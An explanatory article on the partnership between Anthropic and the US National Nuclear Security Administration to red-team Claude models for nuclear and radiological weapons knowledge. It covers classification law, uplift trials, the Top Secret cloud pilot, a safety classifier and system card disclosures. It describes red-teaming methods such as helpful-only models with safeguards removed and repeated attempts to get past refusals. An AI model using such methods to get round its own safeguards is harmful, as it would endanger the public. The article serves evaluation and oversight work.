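# The Anthropic–NNSA partnership to test Claude for nuclear weapons knowledge, 2024 onward

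## What NNSA is and why a company cannot test nuclear knowledge alone

In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons, began testing whether an AI model could help someone build one. The model, Claude, is made by the San Francisco company Anthropic and answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. NNSA ran the first tests in a Top Secret cloud, a set of government-cleared computers cut off from public networks. It later worked with Anthropic on a classifier, an automated system that separates concerning nuclear conversations from benign ones. The test results are secret, so the public has only Anthropic's announcements, a few remarks by officials, and the laws and orders under which the two parties work.

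### The agency and its laboratories

NNSA is a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy (DOE). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, Congress transferred control of atomic energy in 1946 from the Army, which had run the wartime Manhattan Project, to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. DOE later inherited the Commission's weapons work, which is why an energy department is responsible for it.

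NNSA's two main jobs are keeping the US stockpile in working order and stopping other states and terrorists from getting nuclear weapons. NNSA's *Prevent, Counter, and Respond* (2017) argues that much of the work on one supports the other. This overlap matters for AI testing because the people best able to recognise a workable weapon design are the ones who look after real weapons.

NNSA divides its work on outside threats between two offices, according to its fact sheet *Reducing Global Nuclear Threats* (2021). The Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation tries to eliminate dangerous material and limit the spread of material, technology and expertise. The Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation counters nuclear threats and responds to incidents. The fact sheet, published more than two years before the work with Anthropic, also lists artificial intelligence among the technologies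 that might shorten the time needed to develop a weapon.

Public sources connect NNSA's counterterrorism office with AI. Its head, Wendin Smith, spoke for the agency when Anthropic disclosed the testing, and the Future of Life Institute's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, a profile by an AI-risk nonprofit, credits the office with studying AI's effect on nuclear threats through red-teaming. According to NNSA's *Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation*, the office also manages the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, on-call specialists who search for and disable nuclear devices, and traces the origin of stray nuclear material. One of its branches, the Office of Nuclear Threat Science, studies improvised devices and the weapons of aspiring nuclear states, and helps intelligence agencies spot weapons work early. Testing a chatbot requires a similar skill, recognizing which information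 would bring someone closer to building a bomb.

DOE's national laboratories hold much of the underlying knowledge. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and engineer US nuclear weapons. The government owns them, contractors run them, and NNSA oversees them. The counterterrorism office draws on the laboratories' staff and facilities for its tools. In its 2025 account of the classifier, Anthropic thanks the "DOE national laboratories" alongside NNSA but doesn't name those that took part.

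### How developers measure the danger

Red-teaming means having experts try to make a system fail or produce harmful output. Developers usually summarize these tests in a system card, a report released with a model. The card covers weapons under the heading CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

An answer that sounds dangerous proves little by itself, since a library might supply the same information. The relevant measure is uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes a trial in which participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The other also had a "helpful-only" version of Claude, with its safeguards removed so that refusals would not hide its knowledge. The consultancy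 Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic put the uplift at about 2.1 times, and had judged the risk acceptable up to 2.8 times. No plan from either group was free of critical failures.

Anthropic addresses how much uplift is too much in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards a model must have to the dangerous things it can do. Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023 and was in force when the NNSA work began. It covered only catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths, that a model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels. In Anthropic's short summary, a model reaches level 3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines or textbooks,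 or if it shows low-level autonomous abilities. Claude at the time appeared to be at level 2, where a model might give some bioweapon instructions, but they are not useful because they are too unreliable or add nothing beyond what a search engine offers.

The threshold in that summary covered misuse in general, with nothing specific to nuclear weapons. Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, while the NNSA pilot was running, and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card gives a more specific CBRN threshold. A model meets it if it significantly helps someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and to deploy it. Anthropic measured this help against the tools available in 2023. The company has rewritten the policy several times since, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

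### Why the answer key is out of reach

The biology trial depended on the rubric, written for the graders by someone who knew what a good plan looks like. An equivalent rubric for nuclear weapons would itself be a nuclear secret.

Nuclear weapons information is secret from the start, a status lawyers call "born secret", while most other government information becomes secret only when an official decides it needs protection. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), DOE's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has released or moved to another category. New information that fits the definition counts as classified until DOE's Director of Classification rules on it.

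The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can declare privately generated information to be Restricted Data, in writing, even if no government contract was involved. DOE wrote these rules in 2018 with human authors in mind, and it is hard to say how it would treat a correct weapons answer that a commercial model had worked out from public text.

The rules on access are stricter. Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, nobody may see Restricted Data until investigators have looked into their character, associations and loyalty and the government has decided that giving them access is safe. Contractors must agree in writing to apply this rule to their staff. An official or contractor who knowingly passes Restricted Data to an unauthorised person faces a fine of up to $12,500. The maximum prison sentence is ten years for anyone who had reason to believe the disclosure would injure the United States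 or help a foreign nation, and life for anyone who intended that result.

NNSA therefore cannot give Anthropic a list of right answers. Hiring someone with a clearance would not be enough either, because that employee could judge Claude's answers in a secure room but could not write a grading guide for uncleared colleagues or store one on the company's ordinary servers.

Under DOE's rules, a person with access to Restricted Data who comes across suspected Restricted Data in the open literature must not confirm its classification or technical accuracy, because the comment can do more damage than the original text. If a tester at an AI company asked a retired weapons designer which of a model's answers were correct, the designer would be in much the same position, although the model had pieced the answers together from public sources. The designer would have to decline, since even a one-word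 reply could confirm an answer's accuracy.

This undermines the measurement of uplift in two ways. The company cannot tell whether the model's answer is right, and a fluent but wrong answer may be useless to a bomb maker. It also cannot fully establish the baseline, because finding out how much correct information textbooks already contain requires knowing which textbook statements are true.

DOE presumes that much nuclear information is open, including basic physics, most information on civilian power reactors and the general effects of nuclear weapons, but that detailed weapon designs are secret. A company that had its model refuse everything nuclear would shut out engineering students and hospital physicists. The people who know exactly where open information ends and secret information begins hold security clearances.

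A company can do some of this testing alone. It can check whether its model refuses an alarming request, and whether it repeats facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic writes that the secrecy makes evaluation "challenging for a private company acting alone", which is milder than impossible. Secrecy is also not the only reason a developer might leave the testing to others. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic writes that it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own, but it also ran none specific to chemical weapons, and the reason it gives for that is that it puts biology first. Still, a company that wanted to prioritize chemical risk could hire chemists and start testing, whereas for nuclear weapons it would need the government.

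### What the 2023 executive order required

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on AI (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4.1(b) gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until late July 2024, to develop a plan for tools and testbeds to evaluate AI models, and to carry it out as far as law and funding allowed. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model could generate outputs that may represent nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. The Secretary was to do this work only to guard against such threats, and also had to develop guardrails and consult private AI laboratories as appropriate. Section 4.4 gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate, in consultation with the Secretary of Energy, how people might misuse AI for CBRN threats, with a particular focus on biological weapons.

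Companies had a lighter duty. The order required developers of the largest models to report their red-teaming results to the government. Until official testing guidance existed, the required subjects included biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication, but not nuclear weapons. The order therefore left nuclear testing mainly to DOE, and these provisions did not require Anthropic to submit a model to NNSA.

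It is reasonable to infer that the partnership was DOE's way of carrying out section 4.1(b). The work began within the 270 days, and Smith's description of the risk in Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the first public report of the testing, is nearly the wording of the order. Smith speaks of AI's ability to "generate outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks".

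President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), and confirmed the revocation that March in a letter to the Speaker of the House, printed as *House Document 119-28* (2025). A further order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, required senior White House advisers to review immediately everything that agencies had done under the old one. The partnership continued for at least the first months after the revocation, and on 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced the classifier it had built with NNSA, as Axios reported in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The revocation had removed an instruction to DOE, but the rules on Restricted Data rest on an act of Congress, so NNSA remained the only practical judge of what a model knows about nuclear weapons.

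### Timeline

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet card dates the formal partnership to February 2024, but the company's 2025 account of the classifier gives April, which is when testing began according to Axios. Anthropic and NNSA probably reached an agreement in February and began red-teaming in April, but neither has published the agreement.

- February 2024: Anthropic and NNSA begin a formal partnership, by the earlier of Anthropic's two dates.
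- April 2024: NNSA starts red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet.
- October 2024: Biden issues a national security memorandum calling on DOE and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.
- 14 November 2024: Anthropic discloses the pilot through Axios and withholds the findings.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- February 2025: The pilot, by now extended to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reaches its planned end.
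- February 2025: Anthropic describes the partnership in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card and publishes no nuclear results.
- About spring 2025: After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and NNSA start developing safeguards together.
- 21 August 2025: Anthropic announces the classifier, already running on a portion of Claude's traffic.
- After August 2025: Anthropic announces a wider scientific partnership with DOE and lists the classifier among their past projects.
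- 2026: The Trump administration bans federal use of Anthropic's technology.

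## The 2024 pilot with Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret cloud

NNSA could not share the classified information needed to grade Claude's answers, so Anthropic made the model available to the agency. In April 2024, government specialists began questioning Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret cloud. They kept the detailed results, and Anthropic writes that NNSA shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" with it.

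### How Claude reached the cloud

The testers needed a copy of Claude on machines that only cleared people could reach, because a weapons scientist's questions on the public website could give away secrets.

Anthropic arranged this through Amazon, whose cloud division, Amazon Web Services, already offered Claude to commercial customers. According to Axios, Anthropic used that partnership to prepare Claude for government use. Since 2014, Amazon has run a Top Secret cloud region with no internet connection. NNSA was also an Amazon customer. When NNSA (2026) announced a newer cloud project, an Amazon vice president said the company had powered the agency's move to the cloud "from day one". Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has named the system that held Claude in 2024. Amazon's Top Secret region is the obvious candidate, but its use is an inference.

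NNSA began testing Claude about two months before agencies could get it through Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies. Anthropic added Claude 3 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to that marketplace in June 2024, according to its *Expanding access to Claude for government*. The marketplace terms would also have been a poor fit for NNSA. They let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis but still banned using it to design weapons, which is close to what NNSA's testers had to ask about. The testers probably worked under a separate agreement, which neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published.

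It is also unclear what the testers could type into the system. Top Secret is a level of secrecy and Restricted Data is a category defined by subject, so a computer may be approved for one and not the other. In 2026, NNSA announced the first cloud to receive "enterprise authorization" for Secret Restricted Data, also a project with Amazon. An earlier cloud may have had a narrower approval, perhaps for one project. Without any approval for Restricted Data, the testers would have had to keep it out of their questions and plan for the possibility that Claude would produce some in its answers.

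### Two start dates

In the same week of February 2025, Anthropic published two different dates for the start of the work. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives February 2024. A post about an event where scientists from several national laboratories tried out AI models gives April 2024, and links that date to the evaluation of a model in a Top Secret environment with NNSA and DOE laboratories.

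Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024, so a test in February would have required an unreleased copy. This supports the inference that the parties signed an agreement in February and started testing in April.

In its August 2025 account, Anthropic instead writes that it partnered with NNSA "last April", which would date the partnership to April 2024. The phrase could also be read as April 2025, which is impossible because Axios reported on the tests in November 2024. The system card's wording is more careful, so February is the better date for the agreement.

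### Who asked the questions, and about what

Anthropic runs most of its safety tests itself or with help from outside experts. For nuclear weapons, the government did the red-teaming itself, which Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) attributes to the unusual sensitivity of the information. Anthropic has described the testers as NNSA staff in one place and included the DOE national laboratories in another. Both descriptions may be right, since NNSA draws on the laboratories' staff.

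NNSA's counterterrorism and counterproliferation office, led by Wendin Smith, probably housed the project. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), its budget request to Congress, lists among the office's priorities developing and keeping experts who can evaluate what the most advanced AI models know about nuclear and radiological matters "at appropriate classification levels". The request came a year after the pilot began, so it is good evidence of which office ended up with the work but weaker evidence of who did it in April 2024.

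Anthropic told NNSA how it finds and reduces risks in the other CBRN fields, and NNSA adapted the approach to nuclear weapons. Anthropic had worked most on biology, where its testers run uplift trials and prefer long tasks with many steps to attempts to extract single facts. If NNSA adopted these practices, the pilot tested more than whether Claude would reveal a secret. Neither party has described what NNSA kept and what it changed.

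Anthropic has also described the tests' purpose in several ways. According to Axios, NNSA wanted to make sure Claude was not sharing dangerous information and to see whether people could misuse it to develop weapons. In its March 2025 progress report, Anthropic wrote that NNSA was evaluating Claude for "knowledge relevant to nuclear and radiological risk". The February 2025 post gives the broadest description, covering how language models might contribute to nuclear security risks or help address them.

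Measuring a model's knowledge requires a different test from measuring what it will share. A model can refuse to share information it has learned, or share information that is useless to a bomb maker. If it refuses every question, it does perfectly on a test of sharing, but the tester learns nothing about its knowledge. The February 2025 wording also covers defensive uses of AI, which have little to do with whether Claude is safe to sell. DOE has an interest in both the defensive uses and the risks. It wrote in its budget request that AI could help the United States detect weapons programs, but could also help adversaries hide them and lower the barriers to starting one.

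The work concerned nuclear weapons and radiological threats, such as devices that spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, but some press accounts described it as being about nuclear energy. Axios wrote that the testers were looking for "potentially dangerous information about nuclear energy", even though the same article opens with weapons. When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) gave building nuclear reactors as an example of a "concerning" conversation. Anthropic counts conversations about nuclear energy, medicine and policy as benign.

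The mistake is easy to make because reactors and bombs use the same physics and NNSA is part of the Department of Energy. But it reverses the aim, since reactor questions are among those Anthropic wants Claude to answer.

### From Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Claude 3 Sonnet was the middle of three models that Anthropic released in March 2024, less capable than Claude 3 Opus. When Anthropic opened its models to intelligence agencies that June, it offered only Sonnet and Haiku, so Sonnet may well have been the strongest Claude that NNSA could get on a classified system. The first months of the pilot therefore did not test the best model that Anthropic was selling to the public.

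Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and presented it as better than Opus. The pilot then added this model. When the partnership became public on 14 November, the newsletter version of the Axios (2024) story said the pilot had been "just extended through February" so that NNSA could test the newer model. Axios later corrected the web version to say that the pilot ran through February but had not been extended to that date.

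NNSA hasn't said when it started testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet or which version it used. Anthropic released the original in June 2024 and an upgraded model under the same name on 22 October. Axios refers only to the June model. The US and UK AI safety institutes tested the upgrade before its release, as described in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* from NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute.

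Both models named in the pilot had been released by the time Axios reported on it, and Claude 3 Sonnet had been released before the testing began. The pilot therefore could not have delayed the release of either one. If NNSA had found something alarming, Anthropic could have added safeguards or withdrawn the model. Testing continued after the pilot, and Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that it was still working with NNSA on evaluations.

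### The November 2024 announcement

In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. The memorandum directed the Department of Energy to lead, through NNSA, the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the department's release *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, said in the release that the government had "a responsibility to evaluate" the technology's potential impacts. NNSA had been testing Claude for half a year by then, but the release names no company.

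Anthropic disclosed the pilot to Axios about three weeks later. Marina Favaro, who led the company's national security policy, said American industry leads in developing frontier models but the government has expertise needed to evaluate them for certain national security risks. She expected the work to help developers build stronger safeguards. Smith, speaking for NNSA, said the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation" and that AI was at the top of the agenda in many of its conversations.

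Favaro and Smith both argued for having the government do the testing. Neither reported a finding or said that Claude had done well.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publicise the work. A week earlier, it had announced a separate deal with Amazon and the data-analysis company Palantir to supply Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* reports that the system used for that deal could hold information up to Secret, one level below Top Secret. Announcing that NNSA was testing Claude in a Top Secret environment would have helped to sell that system, though this doesn't make the announcement untrue.

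Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. It has published none. It may have shared some privately, but it probably had little to share because it received only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic came closest to publishing a conclusion in its March 2025 progress report, where it called the partnership a success and argued that similar collaborations could work in other sensitive fields. That judgement leaves open how the model performed. In August 2025 Anthropic promised to share its approach to the classifier with other developers, but that would be sharing a safeguard rather than test findings.

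### Was Claude the first frontier model in a Top Secret environment?

Anthropic told Axios that it believed the pilot was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. Microsoft had made a similar claim six months earlier. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported on 7 May 2024 that Microsoft had put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. The model had gone live on 2 May. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology executive, called it the first isolated version and said that about 10,000 people could theoretically use it.

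If NNSA was running Claude in the Top Secret cloud in April, Anthropic was ahead of Microsoft by between two days and a month. The April date comes only from Anthropic, and nobody has published the exact day. Microsoft probably didn't know about the NNSA work, which the press did not report until November.

In spring 2024 NNSA was only testing Claude, and Microsoft's model was also still in testing, so arguing that Microsoft's model wasn't yet in use does little to defend Anthropic's claim. In May 2024 Microsoft's model still had to go through testing and accreditation by the intelligence agencies. DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* describes the 2024 system as a deployment for the Defense Department to test, without approval for wider use. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced in January 2025 that its OpenAI service had authorization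 for Top Secret work. If a trial counts as use, Microsoft's counts from 2 May 2024, and if only approved everyday use counts, neither company had achieved it that spring.

The word "frontier" also does little to support Anthropic's claim, because GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading line of models at the time, while Claude 3 Sonnet was Anthropic's second-best model.

In February 2025, Anthropic claimed to be the first frontier lab to work with NNSA and the DOE laboratories to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. Microsoft's deployment doesn't contradict this, because Microsoft built its system to help intelligence agencies analyze secret information. A year later, Anthropic's chief executive made a broader claim in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), writing that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models in the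 government's classified networks and the first to do so at the national laboratories. The claim about classified networks depends on what happened in the same few weeks of spring 2024, and perhaps on not counting Microsoft, which had installed another company's model.

### What Anthropic and NNSA have not disclosed

Anthropic publishes details of its biological weapons tests, including how long participants worked, how graders scored them and which version of Claude they used. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published these details for the nuclear pilot.

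Some of the secrecy is unavoidable because the right answers are classified, but it is harder to see how publishing the number of testers or hours would help anyone build a weapon. Amazon (2025) outlined a nuclear and radiological test that outside specialists ran on its Nova models. The specialists first red-teamed the models on how non-state groups might acquire or use illicit material, then scored responses to set prompts, and finally ran uplift studies. Amazon also reported using more than 9,700 prompts in 20 categories across its outside red-teaming. NNSA may have had less freedom to share details, since weapon design is more secret than the smuggling of material, but Amazon's example suggests that the order of the stages and the size of the effort can be public.

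The missing facts that matter most to anyone judging the pilot are these:

- The number of testers and their specialties. Three people will try fewer approaches than thirty, and an expert in one part of weapons work may overlook a dangerous answer in another.
- The hours they spent. People often get past a model's refusals only after many attempts. If Claude gave nothing away over a few afternoons, a group willing to spend months might still succeed.
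- The number and type of prompts. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a thousand, a test of 100 prompts will miss the problem about nine times out of ten. The mix matters as well, because a long conversation can draw out help that a single question would not.
- The scoring. A grader could ask whether an answer was accurate, whether it was secret, or whether it would help someone build a weapon. Neither party has said which of these NNSA used, or whether it measured uplift.
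- Whether NNSA had a helpful-only model. Without one, a low score could mean that Claude didn't know the answers or that it declined to give them, which makes a difference if someone later finds a way around the refusals. Anthropic says that it used helpful-only versions in its own CBRN evaluations when they were available, but it hasn't said whether it supplied one to NNSA.
- The results, and the result that would have caused alarm. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has given even a pass or fail. They also haven't said what score would have led NNSA to warn the company, or Anthropic to restrict a model that was already on sale. Without that threshold, a published score would be hard to interpret.

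## Testing of later Claude models and what was published about it

The pilot covered Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic has released more than a dozen models since, and most public information about NNSA's work on them comes from one paragraph that the company repeated almost word for word in its system cards for a year. In April 2026, Anthropic assessed a new model against weapons thresholds that no longer mentioned nuclear or radiological weapons.

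### The nuclear paragraph

In the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published in February 2025, Anthropic says that it leaves nuclear and radiological evaluations to NNSA, does not publish the results, and uses them to develop safeguards with the agency. To protect sensitive nuclear information, NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance.

Anthropic hasn't explained what "high-level metrics" or "guidance" means. The metrics could be one overall score or a page of scores by topic, and the guidance could be a general warning or a list of behaviours to fix. The law on Restricted Data made some limit on what could be shared unavoidable.

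A lightly edited version of the same paragraph is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September, added a link to the announcement of the classifier that Anthropic had built with NNSA. The system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 in November and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 included both the paragraph and the link.

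The paragraph in all five cards is about Anthropic's models in general and never names the model the card describes, so a reader of the Opus 4 card can't tell whether NNSA tested Opus 4. The agency probably did test some of these models, since Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that it was still working with NNSA on evaluations, but nobody has published a list of which ones.

The timing of the nuclear tests is also unclear. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks before public release. The nuclear paragraph contains no commitment to testing before release.

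Anthropic also gives only one use for NNSA's results, which is developing safeguards, and doesn't say whether they affect decisions to release a model. This matters for the Claude 4 launch because Anthropic's policy at the time set a single threshold for all four CBRN weapon types. Releasing Sonnet 4 under AI Safety Level 2 meant judging that the model fell short of that threshold for nuclear weapons as well as biological ones, but the evidence Anthropic reports for this judgement is about biological weapons.

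Anthropic writes in the card that it relies on partners for its chemical, radiological and nuclear assessments, so NNSA's metrics may have factored into the decision. If they did, the company hasn't said what they showed.

### How nuclear weapons left the thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a minor release of 17 February 2026, was the first to omit the paragraph on nuclear and radiological risks. It refers readers to the Opus 4.6 card instead. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.6 only a preliminary assessment, with automated tests and no human trials, because it judged that the model was not notably more capable than Opus 4.6.

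The larger change came on 7 April 2026 with the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic held back from general release. It was the first card under version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had adopted in February. Anthropic stopped using AI Safety Levels as its thresholds and began publishing regular risk reports on all its models together. It also applied two new weapons thresholds:

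- CB-1: the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- CB-2: the model can significantly help more capable groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to do the same with new weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

CB-1 is close to the old CBRN threshold. Both give an undergraduate science degree as an example, and Anthropic still measures the model's help against the tools available in 2023. The main difference is that CB-1 doesn't cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

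Anthropic begins its account of the new policy with a note to readers of its earlier cards, calling the changes in how it discusses evaluations "relatively subtle". The note covers the end of safety levels as thresholds, the heavier emphasis on overall risk and the new risk reports. It doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so the reason for the omission can only be inferred.

One likely reason is that Anthropic kept the thresholds it could test itself. Its coverage of chemical weapons grew while its coverage of nuclear weapons shrank. Up to Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations itself. For Mythos Preview, it had two experts in chemical weapons defence question the model, and it describes automated systems that block the most dangerous chemical content. It could not do the same for nuclear weapons.

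Another reason is that nuclear weapons had played little visible part in the thresholds for some time. The policy also had a higher threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic describes this threshold in terms of raising a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. Removing two weapon types from the policy may have made it match what the company was already doing.

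Anthropic's note on the policy change doesn't link it to the federal ban on the company, which also dates from 2026, though a break in NNSA's testing might have made a nuclear threshold hard to keep.

Anthropic's assessments could still cover nuclear risk in other ways. One threat model in the Mythos Preview card concerns AI that could automate the work of large research teams, and its examples of sensitive fields include weapons development. That threat model would apply to a government with a weapons laboratory, but hardly to an amateur asking a chatbot for help. Anthropic also has a separate framework for regulators, which covers large-scale harms such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people. A nuclear attack would meet that definition, but the definition doesn't commit the company to any particular test for nuclear risk.

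Anthropic kept using the chemical and biological labels. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment as the areas the company assessed under its policy. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 used the CB-1 label for a test of virology knowledge.

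There is no sign that Anthropic replaced NNSA's tests with its own. In February 2026, Anthropic still wrote that it ran no internal nuclear or radiological evaluations. It listed the teams that test its models for dangerous abilities as Bio, Cyber and the newly formed Takeoff Intel. The chapter on weapons tests in the Mythos Preview card describes only chemical and biological work, though Anthropic may employ people with nuclear backgrounds, for instance to work on the classifier.

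| System card | Date | What Anthropic writes about nuclear and radiological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Runs no internal evaluations "directly"; NNSA evaluates its models and returns only high-level metrics and guidance; results unpublished |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Same paragraph, lightly edited |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Same paragraph, without "directly" and with a link to the classifier announcement |
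| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Same as Sonnet 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Same as Sonnet 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | No paragraph; refers readers to the Opus 4.6 card |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | No nuclear passage among the weapons evaluations; thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | Summary names chemical and biological weapons only |
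| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Uses the chemical and biological label CB-1 |

### What Anthropic publishes about biology

The Claude 4 card gives more detail about Anthropic's testing for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. To find out whether its models would help someone plan a biological attack, Anthropic repeated the planning trial it had run for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with groups of 8 to 10 people.

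The control group, working without a model, averaged 25%, while the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. All the participants made critical errors in their plans. Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It considered uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and judged that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower limit, but close enough that Anthropic could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards, so it released the model under AI Safety Level 3 as a precaution.

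The nuclear paragraph, two pages earlier in the same chapter, has no figure at all.

Anthropic published the biology figures, so readers can look for weaknesses in them. The groups were small, and Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points on the control group's average. If that average had been 20% instead of 25%, the uplift for Opus 4 would have been about 3.2, above the 2.8 limit. The uplift also depends on the grading. Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but after Deloitte updated its rubric, the figure for the same model fell to 1.53.

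Outsiders have used this kind of material to review Anthropic's conclusions. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examines the public evidence behind the company's finding that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare expertise needed for a new chemical or biological weapon. Nobody could write an equivalent review of the nuclear work, because the only public evidence is a statement that the work exists.

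Anthropic also withholds some of its biological results and thresholds because it considers them sensitive, but it has those results and shares the complete assessment with its outside testers. NNSA holds the detailed evidence from the nuclear testing, so Anthropic cannot publish it.

Still, Anthropic could publish more without revealing anything about weapons. It could name the models that NNSA tested and say whether the tests came before release. It could also give a one-line conclusion, as it does for other tests by outsiders. For example, several outside groups, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government successor to the US AI Safety Institute, tested whether Opus 4.5 could help with biological weapons. Anthropic summarised their findings in a sentence, saying that the risk had risen somewhat, but not enough to require more protections. Anthropic also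 explained why it raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1.

The best argument against a public rating for nuclear risk is that a high rating would show someone seeking a weapon which model to attack. If NNSA allowed only reassuring ratings, a missing rating would reveal the same thing. Saying nothing about any model avoids this problem. The argument is weaker for basic facts, such as which models NNSA tested and when, provided that it tested every major one. If it tested only some, a list would show which models it had missed.

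### What a developer can decide from high-level metrics

Anthropic's process for choosing safeguards relies on staff who can examine the evidence. For the Claude 4 models, one team tested each model's abilities and wrote a report, which a separate Alignment Stress Testing team reviewed and criticised. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided which safeguards to use. If the nuclear evidence consists of a few figures from NNSA, the second team can check whether the first reported them correctly, but not whether they are sound.

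A summary is still enough for some decisions. If NNSA told Anthropic that a model had crossed a risk threshold, the company could delay the model, limit who could use it or add safeguards without learning which answers worried the testers. Guidance could also help the company decide where to focus its effort, and the classifier is one safeguard that came out of the work. If NNSA gave each new model the same test, Anthropic could see whether the score was rising.

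Explaining why a score had changed would be much harder. If a score for dangerous answers halved from one model to the next, the new model might know less about weapons or refuse more often, or the testers might have used different questions.

Anthropic has met this problem in its biology tests. According to the Sonnet 4.5 card, Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower than other models on one virology task because Anthropic had not used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.1 for that test. Without that explanation, a reader might have concluded that Opus 4.1 was less capable. Anthropic could not detect the same mistake in a nuclear test unless NNSA reported which version it had used.

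How NNSA ran its tests matters most for what Anthropic calls a rule-out evaluation, which is meant to show that a model is below a dangerous level. A low score rules out danger only if the testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. In biology, Anthropic gives its models search tools, revises its prompts after failures and uses helpful-only versions to avoid refusals. It can't confirm that NNSA made an equivalent effort without knowing the agency's methods.

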